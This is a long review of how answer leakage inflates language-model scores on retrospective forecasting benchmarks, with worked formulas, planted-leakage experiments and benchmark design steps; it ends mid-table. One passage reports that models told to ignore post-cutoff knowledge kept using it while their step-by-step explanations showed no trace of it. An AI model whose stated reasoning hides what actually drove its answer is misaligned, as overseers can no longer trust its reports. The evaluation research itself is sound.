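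The case closest to forecasting used news events listed on Wikipedia. After its cutoff, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 7.6 points on the original questions and by 5.0 points on reworded ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 1.0 point on the original questions and rose by 2.8 points on the reworded ones. Rewording may make it harder for a model to connect a question with its training data, which would reduce the leakage itself as well as the drop in accuracy used to detect it. Whether or not it does, a benchmark that a language model wrote from news articles could pass the before-and-after check even though the articles were in the training data.

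### What half a memory is worth

To calculate what a partial memory is worth, Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the honest forecast H part of the way towards the outcome y. If w is the share of the distance covered, the model's forecast is

P = (1 − w)H + wy

Subtracting y from both sides gives P − y = (1 − w)(H − y), so the error shrinks by the factor 1 − w. The Brier score squares the error. If b₀ = (H − y)² is the honest score, the score with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀, and the improvement is

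b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

Take an event that happened and to which the model would honestly have given a 20% chance, so that b₀ = 0.64.

| Share of the distance covered (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Improvement | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.64 | 100% |

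Covering half the distance yields three quarters of the full gain because the error is squared, so halving it leaves a quarter of the original penalty.

The formula also implies that leakage inflates scores most on surprising outcomes that the training data covered well. If, without leakage, the model would have given a 95% chance to an event that happened, b₀ is 0.0025, and remembering the outcome perfectly could improve the score by at most that much. Two benchmarks in which the model has seen 10% of the answers could therefore have very different amounts of inflation, depending on which 10% it saw.

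The assumption excludes misleading leaks, such as an early report that turned out to be wrong. The formula also applies only to squared errors. On a coding problem that a model either solves or fails, a model that half remembers the solution gets roughly half the gain of one that remembers it fully.

### A known cutoff or a clean model for comparison

To measure leakage, the tester needs to estimate what the loss before the cutoff would have been without it. Zhang and Stadie offer two methods for doing this.

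The first method is to look for a sudden jump in the loss at the cutoff. Suppose the average loss is 0.14 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.17 on those that resolved just after. A model's legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so the jump of 0.03 measures leakage there. Economists call this regression discontinuity. It assumes that the loss without leakage would change smoothly through the cutoff, and estimating leakage a year earlier would require extrapolation.

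The measurement also needs the right cutoff date for each model. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. They consider the release date the only safe upper limit, and even a model's release date can be too early if someone later updates its built-in instructions. Some models have no single cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found one or two breaks in most models' knowledge and three in Mixtral-8x22B.

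Even with the right cutoff date, the jump at the cutoff can understate leakage. The training data may contain few articles about the last weeks before the cutoff, so the model learns less about those outcomes. Some questions that resolve just after the cutoff were also practically decided before it, so the model does well on them without leakage.

The second method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the model with another whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Suppose the audited model's loss rises from 0.12 before the cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the clean model's loss on the same questions rises from 0.17 to 0.20. The estimated leakage is

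(0.18 − 0.12) − (0.20 − 0.17) = 0.03

and the corrected loss before the cutoff is 0.15. The clean model does not have to be equally good, because a constant difference in skill cancels. But its honest performance has to change by the same amount from one period to the other. A model too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge fails this condition, and the method then counts the other model's recency as leakage.

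### Planting leakage on purpose

Nobody knows how much a commercial model has memorised, so Zhang and Stadie tested the methods on models in which they had planted the leakage. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 ForecastBench questions that resolved before a pretend cutoff of April 2026. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, but were otherwise the same, so both copies gained the same background knowledge.

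For each question, Zhang and Stadie randomly chose to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The difference between the two copies' Brier scores was practically zero (−0.003) with no documents, about 0.01 with one, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

As the formula predicts, inflation occurred mostly on hard questions. With 64 documents, it rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions were within the margin of error for seven of ten groups, but they were too high for the hardest questions, where the model used less of the information in the documents.

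The formula fits less well at low doses. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts moved and got 0.24 for one document and 0.42 for 64. Under the formula, one document should have produced almost two thirds of the inflation of 64, but the measured share was about a sixth. One possible reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were No, which made the model lean towards No on every question, and this lean looks like memory on questions that resolved No.

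The lean towards No also distorted the estimate at the cutoff. The jump was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024, and 0.012 for the other copy. The lean barely worsened the score before April 2026, when few questions resolved Yes, but worsened it by 0.028 afterwards, when twice as many did. A jump can therefore be a sign of contamination and still exaggerate how much contamination improved the earlier scores.

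The ordinary before-and-after comparison did no worse in this experiment, giving gaps of 0.053 for the leaky copy and 0.001 for the other copy. The evidence against it comes from the five commercial models, where recency or the mix of questions had a larger effect.

### Results on public models

Zhang and Stadie then used both methods to look for leakage in models from several developers. For the first group below, they measured the jump at each model's own cutoff relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. For the second, they used GPT-5 as the clean model and July 2025 as the boundary. The last column gives the amount of leakage that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

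| Model | Estimated leakage | 95% interval | Detectable amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jump at own cutoff* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| *Compared with GPT-5* | | | |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
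| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

None of these estimates is significantly above zero, but leakage may still be present, because the smallest amount the tests could reliably detect was about 0.05 to 0.11. Planting sixteen documents per question inflated scores by about 0.04, which is below every detection threshold in the table. In a few cases, the intervals rule out leakage somewhat smaller than these thresholds. If GPT-5 was a suitable comparison, MiniMax-M3's excess leakage before July 2025 was probably no more than 0.026, but 0.07 remains possible for Qwen3.5.

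The comparisons with GPT-5 could also miss leakage in Qwen3.5. Its developers give only the year of its cutoff, 2026, so it may have memorised outcomes from both before and after July 2025. If it memorised both equally, the estimate would be zero. The estimate also depends on the choice of clean model. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate for Qwen3.5 from 0.020 to 0.055.

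Zhang and Stadie did find a jump for GPT-5.5 when they used a better baseline, the live forecasts of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1. ForecastBench keeps these forecasts, which were made while its questions were still open and so cannot contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

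This is the strongest sign of leakage in any of the forecasting models, but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. With 120 days on either side, the jump was 0.061, but the same kind of comparison produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. The smaller estimate of 0.034 in the table is still consistent with leakage, because both comparison models there had cutoffs in January 2026 and could have memorised the same outcomes. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a trace of contamination and say they do not mean it as an accusation.

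They also checked that the method detects leakage already documented in public models. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's success rate showed a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's showed one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither had a significant jump at the other's cutoff. GPT-4o's result held when they compared problems of equal difficulty, but Claude's became uncertain.

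Extending the comparison to newer models gave a leakage estimate of −11.9 points for GPT-5, because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems. Leakage that negative makes little sense, so the assumption that both would change equally must have been wrong.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Some testers still use questions that resolved before a model's cutoff and instruct the model to forget the answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions. The first 201 resolved before all the models' cutoffs, and the other 276 resolved after them. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

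The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets, which should have disappeared if the instruction had fully worked. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%. Elections and wars get much more news coverage, which may make their outcomes harder to suppress.

The study has two pieces of good evidence that the later questions weren't simply harder, which is a concern in this before-and-after comparison too. First, Metaculus users' forecasts from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so people found them about equally difficult. Second, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which resolved before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2 but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204.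 On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21.

Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from knowing more about the events of late 2024 rather than remembering outcomes. That difference would matter in an ordinary backtest, but it does not matter here because the instruction ruled out everything after 2022.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Of the step-by-step explanations requested from reasoning models, 98.8% contained nothing from after the permitted date. These models still had a larger gap than the others, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

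*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) compares a model's forecasts on the same question instead of comparing different questions. Eliseev and Seleznev gave a model a few economic statistics, told it to use no other knowledge from after a past date, and asked for a forecast. They then repeated the request, changing only the current date to one far beyond the model's release. A model that followed the instruction should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did. The test can show that a model's memory is affecting its forecasts, but not how many points to subtract from its score.

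### Flagging answers that look too good

Another shortcut is to remove questions whose answers seem to be in the models' training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions. A question counted as probably leaked if all three models gave a probability above 95% and it resolved Yes, or below 5% and it resolved No. This rule flagged 27.1% of the questions.

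Many of the flagged questions were probably just easy. When they are removed, the human crowd's Brier score also worsens, from 0.084 to 0.100. That implies a crowd score of about 0.04 on the flagged questions, even though people forecast them before anyone knew the outcomes.

The rule also biases scores against confident forecasts, because it removes them only when they are right. Suppose three models with no leaked information each give a 97% chance to the same 100 events, and 97 of the events happen. Each model's Brier score is 0.029. The rule removes the 97 correct forecasts as suspected leaks and keeps the three wrong ones, on which each model scores 0.94.

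The flag misses partial memories, because a leak that moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.75 does not bring it near the threshold. Spiro used the flag to check whether different models make similar errors, and the conclusion was the same with and without the flagged questions. The flag would be a poor way to correct a model's score.

### Leakage on both sides of the cutoff

The cutoff methods are designed to detect memory, and they can miss every leak that comes from the questions themselves. Zhang and Stadie do not make this argument, but it follows from adding one term to their equation:

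observed loss = honest loss − leakage from memory − leakage from the question

Leakage from the question usually continues past the model's cutoff, unlike leakage from memory. A question about a lorry carrying honey on the Harrow Bridge reveals its answer whether the accident happened a month before the cutoff or a month after it. Closing dates that reveal an early Yes and rules that admit only resolved questions also cause leakage equally in both periods.

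In the earlier example of 1,000 questions forecast on their opening day, a rule that used leaked closing dates improved the score from 0.21 to 0.055. Suppose a model uses the rule on two such sets, one from before its cutoff and one from after. It scores 0.055 on both, so there is no jump at the cutoff and the test detects none of the leakage.

Comparison with a clean model doesn't help detect this leakage, because the clean model receives the same questions. If it also uses the closing dates, its loss is low in both periods. If it doesn't, the audited model has a constant advantage, which the method treats as a difference in skill and cancels out.

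Leaky questions can even make memory harder to detect, because they leave less loss for it to remove. A model that moves its forecasts halfway to the true outcomes removes three quarters of its remaining loss. That lowers a loss of 0.21 by 0.158, which would be easy to detect, but it lowers a loss of 0.055 by only 0.041, which is below every threshold in the table of public models.

If the leaks are stronger on one side of the cutoff, they do not cancel and can look like memory. This could affect the GPT-5.5 result. Zhang and Stadie's prompt included each question's resolution date, but they do not say whether it was the scheduled or actual date. If it was the actual date, GPT-5.5 could have inferred some Yes answers from early dates, while the older models, which forecast live, could not. Part of the jump would then come from the dates if an unusually high share of the 60 questions before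 the cutoff resolved early. Repeating the test with only scheduled dates in the prompt would show whether this happened.

A tester can look for leakage from the questions by comparing the overall level of a model's backtested and live forecasts, rather than by looking for a change at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie's data allow a rough version of this comparison. On the same questions, the backtested forecasts were higher than the live ones by 2.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1, as one would expect if the dates in the prompt hinted at Yes. But DeepSeek's backtested forecasts scored 0.016 worse than its live ones, so any such hints do not seem to have improved its score. The two sets may also differ for other reasons, such as how the testers prompted the models.

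## Hindcast and other replays of closed prediction markets

A replay asks a model to forecast the outcome of a closed prediction market as of a past date, using a frozen archive of documents that nobody can edit instead of the live web. Software hides every document dated after the as-of date, so the model doesn't see the updated pages that slip past a search engine's date filter. The model's forecast is compared with the market's price on the as-of date.

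For *Hindcast*, Ye and colleagues built the archive from 20 Reddit forums, covering January 2024 to January 2026. It holds 18.3 million documents, of which 220,943 are posts and the rest comments. A model can search the posts, open the comments below them and look up what else an author has written. Each of these tools sends the as-of date to the database, which returns only documents created earlier. The model can narrow a search but can't remove the date limit, so enforcing it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

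Filtering by votes and comments may leak a little later information. Ye and colleagues dropped documents with a vote score below 5 and posts with fewer than three comments. They describe the data as captured at posting time, but votes and comments take a while to arrive, so some may date from after the as-of date. For example, a post that predicted an upset could have passed the filter because readers upvoted it after the upset happened. The effect is probably small because the thresholds are so low.

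### What the archive added

Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket markets. All nine were released before the markets' period began. Each model forecast each market five times without the archive and five times with it.

| Model | Brier score without archive | With archive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
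| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 |

Eight of the nine models improved with the archive. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Only three models beat that score without the archive, and six did with it. The results tables contain no scores for the market price, so they don't show how any model compares with the traders.

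The archive helped most on sports and awards, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts in the weeks before the result. It did the most harm on entertainment, where nearly all the markets were about whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved No. Models without the archive stayed near the low base rate and were usually right, but models with it treated fans' excitement about a song as evidence. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse overall with the archive, which Ye and colleagues attribute to long chains of reasoning that left too little room for the evidence.

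The improvement in Brier scores is less impressive when compared with the change in correct answers. By Ye and colleagues' counts, the archive turned three more markets from right to wrong than from wrong to right across eight of the models combined (all but Qwen3-32B). Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66% to 60%, but its Brier score improved because its wrong answers became less confident.

Some of that caution may come from the prompt, which differs between the two set-ups even though Ye and colleagues write that they differ only in whether the model consults the archive. Without the archive, the prompt is little more than a request for a probability. With it, the model is also told to start from a base rate, choose among suggested ranges such as 0.40 to 0.60 for uncertain questions, and move away only if the evidence clearly favours one side. Running the longer prompt with an empty evidence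 report would show how much of the gain comes from the prompt alone.

### Markets chosen for the evidence behind the winner

The archive is sealed against later documents, but the choice of markets is not sealed against the outcome. Ye and colleagues began with 3,427 markets that had resolved Yes or No. For each, a language model searched the archive up to the closing date and graded what it found by how well it supported the side that had won. Only markets with a grade of "strong" could enter the test. (The description leaves some doubt about whether strong evidence for the losing side could also earn that grade, but the stated purpose of the search was to measure support for the winner.)

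They defend the step by arguing that a market can test a model's use of Reddit only if Reddit discussed the event beforehand. That is a good reason to require discussion, but it does not justify requiring that the discussion point to the right answer. This second requirement tends to remove upsets, as in *PROPHET*.

Suppose Reddit users clearly favour one side in each of 100 markets, and the favoured side wins 75 of them. The table gives Brier scores for three ways of forecasting, first on all 100 markets and then on the 75 that such a filter would keep.

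| Probability given to the favoured side | All 100 markets | The 75 markets kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, ignoring Reddit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75%, the honest forecast | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

Reading Reddit sensibly improves the score by 0.063 across all the markets, but the same forecasts appear to improve it by 0.188, three times as much, on the markets the filter keeps. The filter also changes the ranking of the forecasters. Someone who treats every favourite as a certainty does no better than a coin flip on the full set but scores perfectly on the filtered one. Comparisons between models on the filtered set will therefore favour those that follow the Reddit crowd most boldly, and comparisons with and without the archive will overstate the archive's benefit.

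The models in *Hindcast* fell far short of such gains, partly because they often failed to find the evidence. All 216 markets had passed as strongly supported, but support is much easier to find when the answer is already known. When the models searched for themselves without knowing who had won, they rated the evidence strong on an average of between 20 and 100 markets, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, which had also done the original grading, had the highest average.

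Ye and colleagues' limitations section covers the archive's narrow range of forums and the short forecasting horizon, but not the use of outcomes in selection. The size of the gain from retrieval in *Hindcast* is harder to trust than the finding that retrieval usually helps, which is supported by tests that never required the evidence to favour the winner. Search tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models in *Forecast-Dojo*. They also improved all eight models in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), although some of that test's questions came from writers who could see the outcomes.

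### What balancing does to the comparison

Ye and colleagues also defend balancing the outcomes, because 83% of the pool resolved No and always guessing No could otherwise look accurate. Balancing makes well-calibrated forecasts look too low, and it can also change the conclusion about the archive.

Qwen3-32B's score improved by 0.055 with the archive. Suppose this was the average of a 0.15 improvement on Yes markets and a 0.04 deterioration on No markets, as might happen if enthusiastic posts push every forecast towards Yes. In the original mix of outcomes, the change would be

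0.17 × 0.15 − 0.83 × 0.04 = −0.008

so the archive would do slight harm. The published tables don't split the scores by outcome, and the figures of 0.15 and 0.04 are invented, but the chart questions show that enthusiasm on Reddit can push forecasts the wrong way.

Balancing also lets a model improve its score by moving its confident forecasts towards 0.5, even if it has learned nothing about the events.

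The balance between Yes and No answers holds only for the set as a whole. If nearly every entertainment market resolved No, the markets on other subjects must have resolved Yes more than half the time. A model that learned this pattern from similar data could use a market's subject as a clue to its answer.

### The date of the forecast

*Hindcast* dates each forecast to the day before the market closed, or to 31 January 2026, the archive's last day, if the market closed after that. Most did, and the median forecast comes 23 days before the close.

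The cap also helps prevent leakage, because the markets forecast on 31 January all share an as-of date that reveals nothing about how any of them ended. For the remaining markets, it matters whether "closed" means the scheduled or the actual end, which Ye and colleagues don't specify. The prompt gives the question, the market's rules and the as-of date, but has no separate field for the closing date. The model can still see a deadline if the question or rules mention it. If "closed" means the actual end, a model that sees an as-of date long before the deadline could infer that the market resolved Yes early, as in the Autocast competition.

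Early resolution could also have affected the pool, which came from 7,913 markets with two possible answers. Of these, 4,486 had no Yes or No result. Some may have offered other answers, such as the names of two teams. If others were still open, the markets with distant deadlines that entered the pool would mostly be those that had ended early.

Ye and colleagues defend their choice of as-of date by testing earlier ones. They ran two models with the date set at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time between each market's opening and its resolution. The scores hardly changed. With the archive, Qwen3-8B scored 0.216 at the earliest date and 0.215 at the latest, and Ministral-8B scored 0.244 at both. They conclude that the models had gained nearly all they could from the archive well before the markets resolved, and that the late forecast dates did not produce the main result.

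The test is weaker than it looks because the archive ends before most of the markets close. For example, if a market was open for 60 days and closed 23 days after the archive ended, the archive's last day is day 37 of the market. The 75% date falls on day 45 and the 100% date on day 60, so the model searches the same documents at both dates.

The test does give some reassurance about leakage through the dates. Without the archive, both models' scores also stayed flat (Qwen3-8B moved from 0.256 to 0.259). If the models had been comparing the as-of date with the deadline, their forecasts should have improved as the date approached the market's real end. Both models are small, though, and a stronger one might make that comparison.

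### Dates shown in other replays

Three other replays make different choices about what the model sees.

| Replay | When the model forecasts | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| *Hindcast* | The day before the close, or 31 January 2026 if earlier | Question, rules and as-of date |
| Bench to the Future 2 | Around the time the question was written, in October 2025 | Question and rules, with the first and last day of the period |
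| *FutureSim* | Any day from 24 December 2025 until the question resolves | Question, background, rules, current date, resolution date, and the answers to questions already resolved |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Three to ten dates, the last at least two days before the recorded close | Question, rules with the resolution date, and forecast date |

None of the four puts a market price in the prompt.

### Pages stored before the outcome

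FutureSearch, whose staff had criticised the Center for AI Safety's forecaster, stores the evidence before anyone knows the answer. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) attached tens of thousands of web pages to each question. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that the company's research agents collect whatever they can find about a question while it is still open, and that later models search only this collection.

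The second edition has 1,417 questions written in October 2025 and about 10,100 stored pages for each. The questions and pages came before the outcomes, so neither could depend on them. However, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, removed 82 of the original 1,499 questions afterwards, including some whose answers people could have known before the question was posted and some with mismatched dates.

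Dates are easy to mismatch in such an archive. One question asked whether Nigerian university lecturers would declare a new national strike between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The model's research included a report of union votes held on 20 October, five days into that period. The effective as-of date is the date of the newest stored page, regardless of the date the question suggests. The later date is harmless if the question was still open then, but it would be unfair to compare the model with a person who had forecast on 15 October.

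The order of the search results is a more serious weakness. The search tool sends each query to today's Google and then drops every page outside the archive, so the ranking can leak later information, as in date-filtered search. Wang and colleagues note that the tool's developers acknowledge this.

Liptay and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Four models could use either the archive, which they searched themselves, or research summaries that an earlier project had gathered from the live web for the original forecasts.

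| Model | Searching the archive | Reading the earlier summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

If the ranking leaked much about the outcomes, all four models should have done clearly better with the archive. Only Claude did, and it may have searched better than the earlier project. Liptay and colleagues also cite as evidence for the tool that models using it forecast more accurately than earlier models with the live web, but a leak would also have raised accuracy.

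Stored pages can't stop a model from remembering what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to know things that nobody knew in October 2025. FutureSearch therefore has to keep collecting new question sets and is now on its third edition, with 2,386 questions. Wang and colleagues note that each set must be planned before the period it covers.

Frozen archives also restrict the tools a model can use and cut it off from the wider web, according to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). The paper's own system filters live search results instead, but the filter has access to each question's answer. Wang and colleagues report that the filter once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

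### News replayed day by day

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) releases the news one day at a time. A model starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions and about 7.1 million articles. Each time it advances a day, new articles arrive and some questions resolve, and it can revise its forecasts for the rest. The archive has its own search tool, built on a language model that finished training in mid-2025, so later events cannot influence how search results are ranked.

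Resolution dates are less well protected. Goel and colleagues moved each question's resolution date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer. This stops a model from forecasting after the answer is out, but the model also gets the revised date from the start. One question, about who will be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, has a resolution date of 6 March 2026. Nobody in December could have known that the answer would be settled that day. For an election question, a date just after the vote suggests a clear winner, while a date weeks later suggests long coalition talks.

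The questions were generated from Al Jazeera articles published after the events, so they have the same faults as other back-generated questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost points by forecasting outcomes such as "no new appointment". That forecast is sensible for many positions, but a question about an appointment usually comes from an article reporting that someone was appointed.

Question selection in *FutureSim* works partly in the opposite direction to selection in *Hindcast*. Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer confidently with information from June 2025 or earlier, which excluded many cases where the obvious forecast was right. They also removed questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, because the recorded answers might be wrong. On 229 of the 330 remaining questions, none of the top four models ended with the right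 answer as its first choice. The best model in the main test, GPT-5.5, got 25% right. Like the scores in *Hindcast*, that figure doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary questions, where GPT-5.5 would probably score higher.

### Evidence judged without the answer

*Forecast-Dojo*, by a different team (Liqin Ye and colleagues), also keeps only events for which the archive holds enough evidence. But unlike in *Hindcast*, the language model that judges the evidence does not receive the recorded outcome, so events where the news pointed the wrong way can stay in the benchmark. The same model also checks for articles that reveal the result. Together, the two checks removed 148 of the last 378 evaluation events.

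Both checks use a single date, two days before the recorded close, but the forecasts go back much further. About 59% of the archive's articles carry their publication date, even though the stored text may come from a later update. Suppose an article was published on 1 April and updated on 20 April, and the market closed on 30 April. The article would pass a check against 28 April, but a model forecasting on 5 April would also receive it and read news from two weeks later. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their news archive by giving each page its capture date.

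An earlier filter does use the outcome. It drops an event as too easy if the market gave the eventual result more than about 95% on average. Like Spiro's rule for flagging leaked answers, it therefore removes confident forecasts only when they are right. The same step favours events where the price moved towards the right answer, because it keeps an event with a small drift towards that answer but drops one with an equally small drift away. This may exaggerate how much forecasts improve as an event unfolds.

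The step removed 45 of 423 evaluation events, so its effect is probably modest. It also makes the traders look worse than they were, which strengthens the main comparison, because the market still beat the best model on the remaining events, scoring 0.498 against 0.546 (lower is better).

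## How to design a retrospective forecasting test

Leakage is much easier to prevent before the outcomes are known than afterwards. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) picked 150 open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and saved search results for them every two days. Once the questions had settled, models forecast them from the saved results.

The table lists the steps of such a test in order. "Proposal" marks a suggestion that follows from the earlier cases but that no benchmark in them uses in this form.

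| Step | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save every question when it opens, and record what becomes of it | Planning months ahead | Published (*ForecastGym*) |
| 2. Admit questions by deadline | Losing long-range questions | Published (Lehmann; Paleka and colleagues) |
| 3. Set forecast dates from the schedule | Losing dates that fall after an early resolution | Published (Halawi and colleagues) |
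| 4. Show the question as it stood on the as-of date | Storing copies of the text | Published (ForecastBench) |
| 5. Freeze the documents and their ranking | Paying for searches; no access to other pages | Published (*ForecastGym*) |
| 6. Record each model's cutoff and release date | Waiting for new questions when a new model comes out | Published (Paleka and colleagues) |
| 7. Check for leaks before publishing | Extra model runs | One check published, three proposals |
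| 8. Report baselines, intervals and remaining leaks | A less impressive headline | Published (several sources) |

### Saving questions as they open

On the day a question opens, the tester saves its text, rules, answer options, source and deadline. Later, the tester records whether the question resolved Yes or No, was voided or is still pending. Without records of the void and pending questions, nobody can check whether the outcomes influenced which questions entered the test.

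*ForecastGym* accounts for all 150 of its questions. The platform cancelled one and five were still pending, which left 144 to score. We propose using a full record like this to calculate the best and worst cases for a model's score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.218 on the 144. Adding the five pending questions would lower that to 0.211 if its forecasts on them were perfect, and raise it to 0.244 if those forecasts were all certain and wrong. That range is wider than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four ranked models, although the pending questions would probably affect all four in similar ways.

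Filters are safe if they use only what is known on the day of selection. Tao, Li and Fan left out markets priced below 10% or above 90% on that day. This removes easy questions whether or not the favourite goes on to win.

A tester who starts after the events can still base questions on schedules published before them. For a test dated 1 July 2026, Wang and colleagues had a language model look for upcoming announcements in calendars published before that date. A fixed rule then set each threshold. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The rule prevents a writer who has seen the estimate published in August from picking a threshold that makes the answer obvious or surprising. This approach is quicker than saving questions as they open, but it depends on writers following the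 rules, and some of the questions in this set came from writers who could see the outcomes.

### Writing questions before the event

Language models can make up for the shortage of platform questions without leaking the outcomes if they write the questions before the events.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at FutureSearch used agents to write forecasting questions. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, the agents started from 2,000 news articles and 500 company revenue forecasts, searched the web for background, and wrote 14,073 draft questions about the rest of the year. Other agents checked whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, which later became the basis for the second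 edition of Bench to the Future.

Three agents looked up the answers in January 2026, and a fourth broke ties. They resolved 436 questions Yes (29.1%) and 1,058 No, and declared five void. An expert then resolved a random 100 by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been void. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 4.9% of the resolutions are errors (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of the questions should be void (1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The interval for void questions includes 8%, so the sample doesn't establish that the agents write better questions than people do.

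If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster who knew every true outcome would still score 0.02. The errors are unlikely to be random, because an agent that finds no report of an obscure event tends to conclude that it didn't happen. The agents got one question wrong, on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because the answer required searching a database. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the full set, so a tester might check only the questions on which the agents disagreed and a random sample of the rest.

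### Deadlines and forecast dates

The tester includes a question only if its deadline had passed by the collection date, since otherwise answers that can arrive early are over-represented. *ForecastGym* shortens the wait this rule requires by choosing questions due to close within 14 days, but such a test does not measure long-range forecasting.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), which also had to drop 35 events under this rule, warns that the bias can return during analysis if researchers group forecasts by how long before the event they were made. That length of time depends on when the event happened, so even a perfect forecaster would seem to give probabilities that were too low for events that came soon and too high for the rest. Grouping forecasts by the time left until the deadline avoids this.

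Forecast dates also have to come from the schedule. The code in Alur and colleagues' appendix counts back from a market's close, which is safe only if it uses the scheduled close. For ForecastBench's template questions, Murphy describes dates that run forward instead, with outcomes due at fixed intervals such as 7, 30 and 90 days.

*ForecastGym* takes a forecast every two days until the deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first. Early settlement only removes later dates, so the schedule leaks no information. But the headline scores use each question's last forecast, which comes just before the settlement if the question settled early. A model could exploit that only if it could identify which forecast was its last. Tao, Li and Fan also report an average over all the dates, which is safer.

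### The text and the documents

The model should see the question's saved text, its scheduled deadline and the as-of date. It should not see the status, the actual closing time, trading totals or later edits.

Freezing the documents keeps out later changes to the pages, and freezing the search results also preserves their ranking. Tao, Li and Fan measured the leakage that this prevents. For 60 settled questions, they used date filters to repeat searches they had first run while the questions were open. A language model that knew the outcomes judged how many questions had results that nearly stated the answer.

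| Search results | Questions with the answer revealed | Gemini's Brier score |
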